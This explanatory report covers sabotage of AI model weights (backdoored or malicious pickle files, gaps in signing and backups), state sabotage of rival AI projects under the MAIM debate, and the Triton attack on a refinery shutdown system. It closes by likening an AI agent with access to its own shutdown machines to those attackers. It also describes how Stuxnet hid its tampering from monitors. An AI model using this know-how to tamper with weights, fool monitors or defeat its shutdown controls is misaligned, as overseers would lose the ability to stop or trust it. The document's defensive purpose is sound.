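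An insider with access to the master copy of a model could make the same kind of small change that Rowhammer makes in memory, but reloading the model would not undo it. Corrupting the configuration or tokenizer takes less skill, but it usually causes a crash or gibberish, which operators notice quickly. A careful change to the weights could last for months. By then the backups may hold the altered file too, because backup software copies a file whether or not it is correct, and most companies delete their oldest backups on a schedule.

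Replacing a file means putting a different, working file under the expected name, such as a version with a backdoor or last year's model. Checking the signature won't detect an old release, because its signature is still valid. The loading software therefore needs to check the version as well as who signed it.

Deletion, which here includes encrypting files and withholding the key, is the easiest of the three to notice. It may not stop the service immediately, because servers that already have the weights in memory can keep running the model until they restart. An operator who acts in time may be able to save those weights back to disk, though the copy may be less precise than the master, since many companies compress weights before running them. Operators might naturally respond to a strange fault by restarting everything, which could destroy the last copy.

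### Weight files that can run code

A replaced weights file can also contain harmful instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, has traditionally saved weights in a Python format called pickle. Pickle can store almost any kind of Python object as instructions for rebuilding it, and some of these instructions call functions by name. Such a function might arrange numbers into a table of weights, but it could also delete a folder. Python's documentation warns users to load pickle files only from sources they trust.

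An insider with permission to change one weight file can therefore run code on every server that loads it, even with no other access to those servers. The code has whatever access the serving software has, which may include other models, customer data and passwords. Yicai Global reported a rumour that the intern in the ByteDance case had used malware connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models. ByteDance has not confirmed this.

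Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. The file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The file contains no instructions for the loader to follow.

For people who still use pickle, PyTorch restricts what a file can do when it is loaded. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loader permits only a short list of functions by default. This filter is less reliable than a format without instructions, because a filter can have mistakes. Researchers found a way to run code despite the same filter in earlier versions, where it was optional.

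Safetensors doesn't check whether the weights are correct, so a safetensors file can contain a backdoored model. Some models also come with Python code that the user has to run alongside the weights, and this code can do anything a pickle file can.

### Signing a model step by step

To check that the files are the ones the developer released, a company can sign them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, has published a standard method for models of any size or format. The software that carries it out reached version 1.0 in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an announcement from a project that provides free signing tools. It works as follows:

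1. The developer's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The developer signs the whole list and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
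4. Before loading the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature came from the expected signer.

Signing the list of files as a whole prevents an insider from mixing genuine files from different versions. If developers signed each file separately, an insider could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid even though the model produced nonsense.

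The last step requires knowing who should have signed the files. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, tells them to specify a particular IBM email address as the expected signer. If the software accepted any valid signature, an intruder could replace the files and sign them with their own key.

Developers can sign with a long-lived private key or use Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The developer has no permanent key to steal, but has to protect the account just as carefully.

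### What a signature misses

A signature only shows who approved a set of files, so if the saboteur is the person who signs releases, the altered model gets a valid signature. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing software's documentation, advises signers to watch the public log for unexpected uses of their identity. This could expose someone who has stolen a colleague's login, but not an insider who signs models as part of the job. A company that uses its own private key, perhaps to keep unreleased models out of a public log, needs to keep a similar record itself.

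Requiring approval from two people in different teams is a better defence against a dishonest signer. They can check that the hashes match those the training system recorded when the run finished, which would reveal any later change. Neither can tell whether a trillion numbers are correct by looking at them.

The time of signing matters for the same reason. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its online catalogue, so its signatures protect them only from then on. If someone had changed the files earlier, NVIDIA would sign the altered version. OpenSSF argues for signing mainly because the team that trains a model is usually not the one that puts it into service. Signatures protect that handover well but do much less against a saboteur on the training team.

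The check also misses changes made after loading, and an administrator with full control of the server could turn the check off. Attestation can help if another machine withholds work from the server until the server's hardware reports that the approved software is running.

### Deleting a trillion parameters

When a check fails, or the files are gone, the company needs another copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can transfer it in about 27 minutes.

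Some current models are larger. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* gives parameter counts for several Chinese models, including an unconfirmed count for a model ByteDance is still training. The sizes and times below assume two bytes per parameter and full use of the link.

| Model | Parameters | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 43 minutes |
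| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes |
| ByteDance's model in training | up to 10 trillion | 20 TB | 4 hours 27 minutes |

Restoring an unfinished model takes longer, because a checkpoint also contains the training software's working numbers. Commonly there are three of these for each parameter, at four bytes each, bringing the total to 14 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter checkpoint is therefore 14 TB and takes a little over three hours. The company then has to copy the files to its servers and check them.

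Deleting one copy of a model, even the master copy, causes an outage of hours at most if another copy is readily available. To destroy the model, the attacker would also have to reach any copies on disconnected drives. Two terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive, which costs almost nothing compared with retraining the model.

An administrator who controls both the storage and the backups may be able to use a single account to delete both. Companies can prevent this by giving other people control of the backups, requiring two people to approve a deletion, or using storage that refuses to delete or overwrite a file before a set date. They also need to practise restoring the model, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

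### Maersk's surviving copy

A single offline copy proved valuable to the shipping company Maersk when the NotPetya malware struck in June 2017. NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and scrambled the disks of the computers it reached. Paying the ransom could not recover the data. The journalist Andy Greenberg reconstructed what happened at Maersk for *Wired* in 2018.

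Maersk had backups of most of its servers, only a few days old, but it had no backup of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may log in to what. It could not rebuild the network without them. Its roughly 150 domain controllers around the world were each set to copy their data to the others. This protected against losing one of them, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once.

One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The office's connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, so a member of staff flew to Nigeria with the drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to London. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The surviving copy made recovery possible, but Maersk still put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

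An AI developer could easily have the same weakness, although the attacker in this case was not an insider and no AI model was involved. If software keeps ten copies of the weights synchronised, deleting one may delete them all. Even if the weights survive, they are not enough to restart the service if the only copy of the configuration, the signing key or the login system is gone.

### Few copies or several

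RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers who take easy opportunities, level 3 against criminal groups and insiders, level 4 against the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND expected level 5 to take years to reach and to need help from national security agencies.

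Much of RAND's advice, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and running a programme to detect insider threats, also protects against sabotage. But RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That makes sense against a thief, who needs only one copy, but it could make it easier for a saboteur to destroy them all.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of reaching any given copy, independently of the others. With one copy, the chance of theft and the chance of total loss are both 10%. With three copies, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 27%, while the chance of losing all three falls to 0.1%. With five, the figures are 41% and 0.001%. If theft is the greater worry, it is better to keep fewer copies, as RAND advises.

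But the chances of losing each copy are rarely independent. If one administrator's account can delete all five copies, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance that this administrator turns dishonest or loses the password, however many copies there are. Maersk had about 150 copies and would have lost them all without the power cut. Putting one copy under separate control reduces the risk more than adding ten under the same account.

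Encryption removes most of the remaining conflict between preventing theft and preventing sabotage. A thief can't use an encrypted backup without the key, so a company can keep several backups without giving a thief more chances to steal the model. But a saboteur could then make them all useless by destroying the key. Secret sharing reduces this risk by dividing the key into, say, five parts, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it. A thief then needs three parts as well as a backup, and a saboteur who targets the key has to destroy three parts. If each part can be reached with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of reaching at least three is about 0.9%.

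RAND's advice therefore suits the copies that are ready to run, while encrypted backups can be more numerous. The ready-to-run copies remain as exposed to theft as before, and recovery is slower because three people have to bring their parts of the key. Another RAND measure, limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, could slow recovery much more if the backup is behind the same limit. At 10 million bits a second, either a thief or the owner would need more than 18 days to move 2 TB. The owner can instead carry the data out on a drive, as Maersk did, if the security rules allow it in an emergency.

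Backups have little effect on an order to stop a model, because a stored copy isn't running, but they matter when the order is to destroy it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to delete models it had built from its users' pictures. A company would need longer to comply with such an order if it had several offline backups, held by different people and locked against early deletion.

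## State sabotage of a rival's AI project

A government that wants to disable another country's AI system can recruit an employee with access to the training code, break in over the network, interfere with the supply of chips, or bomb the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of when a government would do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

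### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower every rival. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Other states therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not its owner can control the AI.

States can also sabotage a rival's AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and a fragile chip supply chain. A state that tries for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, and that expectation should deter it.

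Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
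4. Physical attacks on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper both describes the world and recommends a policy. It calls MAIM the default, because the major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects and would have reason to. It also advises governments to preserve this situation and make it safer, by explaining what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and accepting inspections. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper doesn't clearly separate the two. A commenter who defends the paper under their article agrees it could have been clearer.

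There is little evidence for the description. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why nobody has yet seen such sabotage, or even threats of it, beyond export controls on chips. Successful covert sabotage would stay secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that states haven't taken the lower steps of the ladder, but better evidence that no state yet thinks the danger justifies the higher ones.

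### Stuxnet

The paper's precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility. The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, which are tubes that spin at very high speed. Stuxnet altered the programs on the small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges.

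An early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The better-known later version changed their speed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report from the security company Symantec, analyzes the later version's code. The motors normally ran at about 1,064 hertz. Stuxnet raised this to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, close to the rotors' limit, and then restored the normal speed. About 27 days later it slowed them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and after another long pause it started again.

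The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how the malware hid these changes from the plant's staff. During the pressure attack, the malware replayed 21 seconds of normal readings in a loop. During the speed attack, it suspended the genuine control program, so the operators' screens kept showing the last normal speeds. It also tampered with the software that engineers used to inspect the controllers, so anyone who looked at the program saw the original code. Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway, so a few more failures each month did not look like an attack.

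Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. They based this on inspectors' reports, which did not record why the machines had failed. Iran admitted only to problems with a limited number. MIRI says that Stuxnet probably affected 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, which fits 1,000 out of roughly 9,000 installed. Only about 5,000 of those were spinning, and the loss equals about 20% of that number.

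Estimates of the delay differ even more. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the US government internally estimated it at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack, and that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by making it more careful. Both accounts could be partly right, because a programme can grow and still fall behind its own plan. Either way, the delay was temporary, and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

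Stuxnet is a good precedent for sabotage but a poor one for deterrence. It worked because the engineers did not know they were under attack, and a government that thinks its failures are accidents has no reason to change its plans. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even when the victim cannot tell who attacked. That seems right, but the victim must at least know that sabotage is a serious possibility.

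### When an attack is worth its cost

An inequality captures the central claim of MAIM. A state attacks if

q × L > C

where q is the chance that the attack causes a useful delay, L is the loss the state fears if the rival's project goes ahead, and C is the cost of escalation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that L = 100 and C = 30. If q is 0.5, the attack prevents an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 30, so the state attacks. If q is 0.2, the attack prevents a loss of only 20, and the state holds back. The break-even value of q is C/L, or 0.3 here.

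Backups and dispersal weaken the threat by lowering q. If a project can continue as long as one of its sites still works, and an attacker has a 70% chance of disabling each site independently, the chance of stopping the project is 0.7 with one site, 0.49 with two, 0.34 with three and 0.24 with four. With these invented numbers, the fourth site makes an attack no longer worthwhile. As with backups, extra sites help only if no single attack can disable them all.

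L matters at least as much as q. If a government expects permanent subjugation and puts L at 1,000, the break-even value falls to 0.03, and even an attack that will probably fail seems worth trying. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the real loss would be much smaller. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an AI system able to do AI research without people could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. This disagreement may be the most important in the debate and the hardest to settle in advance.

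Even if an attack is worth making, the threat of it may not stop the rival. The rival gains G if its project survives and suffers damage K if the attack succeeds, which happens with probability q, so it goes ahead if (1 − q) × G > q × K. With G = 100, K = 20 and q = 0.5, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 10, so the rival goes ahead even if it is sure it will be attacked. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue similarly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state has little reason to halt its project, because it would lose about as much by halting as by being sabotaged.

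To deter the rival in this example, the attacker would have to raise K above 100, probably by threatening things other than the AI project. MIRI calls this a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the rival suffer for trying. MIRI considers punishment much more likely than denial to end in war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less alarming methods. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Their fallback argument is plausible, but slowing a rival down achieves less than deterring it.

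### Knowing when to attack

The inequality assumes that the attacker knows what the rival is building. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the attacker often will not know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leave no visible sign. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.

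Arnold worries that a state could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project, or that it could miss a dangerous one. If the state is only 50% sure that the project is dangerous, the expected benefit in the earlier example falls from 50 to 25, below the cost of 30, so it should wait for better information. But the rival may finish while the state waits, and Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence first may be able to prevent any attack. Each side could therefore feel pressure to strike early on poor evidence.

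Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They say that under most projections rivals would have months or years to notice a dangerous project, and they want governments to agree on inspections and other forms of verification. MIRI finds part of this circular, because the paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state without inspections may not know when to carry out its threat.

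Even with good information, governments would need to decide which projects justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as a threshold, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They also argue that a vague threshold can still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

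MIRI objects that full automation is about the last point at which anyone could still react. AI systems take over research gradually, and research takes much the same skills as ordinary programming. MIRI would prefer a threshold that other countries can check much earlier, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, but it would also block much harmless AI development.

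### How long the damage would last

Stuxnet broke machines that Iran had to replace, but most of the covert attacks on the MAIM ladder would damage software, which a company can restore from a checkpoint or backup. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice interference before training ended, though subtle sabotage could still pass for a bug.

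Malware that destroys AI hardware would do more lasting harm, but MIRI doubts that it would reach enough machines. Different organisations run different equipment, and once the first chips failed, other organisations could cut the power to theirs. MIRI also describes war games in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the players' choices are weak evidence of how well real attacks would work.

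Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This reply is strongest for attacks on factories and data centres, which are also the attacks most likely to start a war. Quiet attacks on software have a lower C but usually also a lower q.

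### The risk of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as their example of successful deterrence. But if that threat deters cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it could also deter the open cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

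Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

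In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the pursuit of total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and don't claim that it works like nuclear retaliation. They expect the escalation ladder to reduce the danger, because a state can begin with a small attack and leave its rival time to negotiate. But the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, since that campaign went from malware to bombs, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

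### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

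Amazon divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that if one fails the others can keep running. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. Amazon's zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, a layout that protects a region against a fire or a power cut but not against an attacker who targets several zones.

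The damage lasted much longer than a software fault would have. Fire and the water used to fight it added to the harm from the explosions. More than six months later, one facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon was still talking in September about restoring its services there, so total destruction seems unlikely.

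These were general cloud facilities, and Iran did not say it was trying to slow anyone's AI research. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Iran was also already at war, so adding data centres to its targets probably did little to escalate the conflict further. A state at peace with its rival would face a much higher C.

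The strikes are therefore poor evidence that states will follow the logic of MAIM, but they show that a few drones can disable a large data centre for months. AI data centres tend to be far larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. They also cost much more, at an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. A developer with copies of its weights on another continent would keep its model after such an attack, but could lose much of the computing power needed to run it or train a successor.

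The risk may already be affecting investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. Officials there have also raised the possibility of underground data centres and drone defences.

### Whether to protect the data centres

Building a data centre underground would protect it from drones but weaken MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only while projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND report,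 also puts resilience ahead of both winning the race and slowing it down.

Both sides accept that protecting an AI project makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Mazarr welcomes this because a state with little chance of success has less reason to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that nobody could stop a well-protected project from continuing towards superintelligence.

Mazarr's approach is clearly better for ordinary security, because the weak passwords and exposed power lines that would let a rival state stop a dangerous project would also help a criminal, a terrorist or a state that had misread the evidence. RAND's higher security levels for model weights would remove many of the same weaknesses. If governments want to be able to stop each other's most dangerous projects, agreed inspections and limits would be safer than deliberately poor protection, although they require some trust,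 which MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

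## The Triton attack on an industrial shutdown system

In 2017, hackers broke into the emergency shutdown system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and installed malware that investigators called Triton. Stuxnet and the Iranian drones damaged equipment that its owners wanted to keep running, whereas this attack targeted equipment meant to shut the plant down. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it is one of very few well-documented attacks on a shutdown mechanism, and the engineers who build such mechanisms have worked out in detail how they fail.

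### How a plant stops itself

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system has one function, to stop the process safely when ordinary control fails. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, and if the reading exceeds a fixed limit, a controller closes valves or cuts off the fuel to a burner. Plants normally give the safety system its own sensors, controllers and valves, so that a single fault cannot disable both systems.

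Designers usually choose valves that need power or compressed air to stay in their running position. If a cable breaks or the controller stops working, a spring moves the valve to its safe position, which makes the system fail-safe.

Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three main processors, which run the same program and vote on the result. *HatMan* (2019), an analysis of Triton by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that engineers design such controllers to fail in a predictable way, so that a plant can plan for the worst case. The controllers also act without waiting for human approval. E&E News, which investigated the attack in 2019, compares them to a household circuit breaker.

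### Two unexplained shutdowns

The hackers had entered Petro Rabigh's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). They stole administrators' passwords and moved through the plant's control network to the safety system. On 2 June they accidentally tripped one of its controllers, and the refinery stopped for a week.

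Schneider's specialists tested the controller, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted with the hackers still inside its network. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, considered the June inquiry too narrow and a missed opportunity to find the hackers. Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a better chance of noticing in the 90 days before the next shutdown, though such signs are much easier to recognise afterwards.

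At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system stopped the plant again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or outside. Idaho National Laboratory says all six infected controllers began a shutdown, while E&E News says two shutdown systems acted and the malware had infected at least six controllers.

The outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, according to the laboratory. That figure seems too low for the complete shutdown the laboratory describes, because E&E News puts the company's sales at more than $9 billion a year, or about $250 million in ten days. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex stopped, which may explain some of the difference.

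The hackers shut the plant down by accident. Their malware contained bugs, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory identifies the anomaly as a failed check on the application code in the redundant processors. The fail-safe design worked, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the malware.

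### The key in the wrong position

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch, which engineers turn to "PROGRAM" to load new software and to "RUN" for normal operation. Triton could install itself only with the key in "PROGRAM", according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the key in "PROGRAM" on the controllers that the hackers overwrote.

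This is a good safeguard, because a hacker in another country cannot turn a key in a locked cabinet. But someone has to walk to the cabinet before and after every software change, and a busy engineer may be tempted to leave the key in the position that allows changes.

The separation between networks had also failed, since the hackers could get from office computers to the safety controllers. Schneider tells customers, in standing instructions that ICS-CERT repeats, to put the safety system on an isolated network and never to connect its engineering workstations to any other network. In the same instructions, it recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in "PROGRAM". The alarm is probably the most useful of these measures, because it works even when people forget the others.

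### What the hackers could have done

Triton gave the hackers remote control of the safety controllers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed it to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Disabling the safety system would not cause an accident by itself, because a plant can run for months without needing it, but an accident could follow if the hackers also disrupted ordinary control. CISA thought it very likely that someone had developed separate malware to do this, but none was publicly known as of February 2019.

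According to the security news site Dark Reading, the controllers monitored burners and sulfur recovery, and a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. E&E News compares the worst case to the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people.

The evidence of what the hackers intended is weaker than the evidence of what they could do. In its first report, FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired, had only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage (quoted in Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast*). They probably wanted more than to interrupt production, since they could have done that by using their access to shut down the plant. Sources told E&E News that the hackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment.

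The hackers also worked to keep their access to the network. When the company introduced login codes sent by text message, the hackers changed the phone numbers in its contact lists so that the codes came to them. After the August shutdown, they broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI.

### The American charges

Iran was the first suspect, because a hacking group linked to its government had also probed Petro Rabigh's network. In October 2018, FireEye instead blamed a state research institute in Moscow, but admitted it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

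In March 2022 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the same institute, which is affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. A grand jury had charged him in June 2021 with conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. These charges are allegations, and the first two each carry up to 20 years in prison. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia. The United States offered a reward of $10 million for information about the defendants in this case and a related one.

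The indictment also accuses the group of researching similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and trying unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, confirmed that the same attacker had broken into another facility besides Petro Rabigh.

### Failing to stop and stopping by mistake

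A shutdown mechanism can fail to stop a system when it should, or stop it when it should not. The hackers at Petro Rabigh were apparently preparing to keep the shutdown system from stopping the plant in an emergency when they triggered an unnecessary shutdown.

Making one failure less likely often makes the other more likely. If engineers set the pressure limit just above the normal level, the safety system will react to every emergency but also to many harmless fluctuations. A higher limit prevents most of these false stops but leaves less time to act in a real emergency. Frequent false stops can also lead to the first failure, because tired staff may bypass a mechanism that keeps interrupting their work.

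Engineers can calculate how often a mechanism will fail to stop a plant. Suppose one channel, made up of a sensor, a controller and a valve, develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Staff test it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours, and a fault remains hidden until the next test. The chance that the channel has failed *t* hours after a test is about λ*t*, which rises from zero to λT, or 0.00876, just before the next test. The average is λT/2, or about 0.0044, so the channel would fail in roughly one emergency in 230.

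With two-out-of-three voting, the plant has three channels and stops when any two of them signal a stop. The mechanism fails if two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that both channels in a given pair have failed is (λ*t*)², so the total is about 3(λ*t*)². The average of *t*² over the interval is T²/3, so the average chance of failure is (λT)², or about 0.00008, which means the mechanism would fail in about one emergency in 13,000. Voting also reduces false stops, because one faulty channel cannot stop the plant alone.

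These figures assume that the channels fail independently. In practice, three identical controllers can share a design fault, and one technician can set all three sensors wrongly. If 10% of failures have a common cause that disables every channel, those failures contribute 0.1 × λT/2, or about 0.00044. Independent failures contribute (0.9 × λT)², or about 0.00006, for a total of about 0.0005. Voting then makes the mechanism nine times as reliable as a single channel, compared with 57 times if all failures were independent. A fourth channel would hardly help, because almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

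More frequent tests reduce both kinds of failure. The table shows the chance of failing when needed, assuming that a test finds every fault and does no damage.

| Arrangement | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.00037 |
| Two out of three, 10% common cause | 0.0005 | 0.00004 |

A single channel with a monthly test is slightly more reliable than three channels with a yearly one.

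### Why voting does not stop an attacker

The arithmetic applies to parts that fail by chance, but an attacker who reaches all three channels can make them fail together, leaving no healthy majority to outvote them. The three processors in a Triconex controller run the same program, which engineers load from one workstation, so an attacker who controls that workstation can change all three.

If there is a 1% chance that an attacker has disabled the controllers when an emergency comes, the shutdown mechanism has at least a 1% chance of failing. That is twenty times the chance of failure from random faults, and adding more voting processors does not reduce it. The yearly test may not reveal the attack, since malware could let the test succeed and block a real shutdown the next day.

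An attacker who controls both the ordinary controls and the safety system can also choose when to cause an emergency and make the safety system fail at the same time, whereas the calculation treats the two events as independent. The remaining protection is then whatever the attacker cannot reach, such as a relief valve with no software or network connection, which opens when pressure overcomes a spring.

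### Building a shutdown mechanism for AI

Separating the shutdown mechanism from the system it has to stop is the refinery principle that transfers best to AI. An AI agent that can log in to the shutdown machines, or edit their code, has roughly the access that the hackers had at Petro Rabigh. The separate control plane that TechTarget describes therefore needs its own machines and accounts, and its own way of cutting power or network access. The FBI recommends one-way links for data that leaves a safety system, and an AI developer could use them to monitor its shutdown machines.

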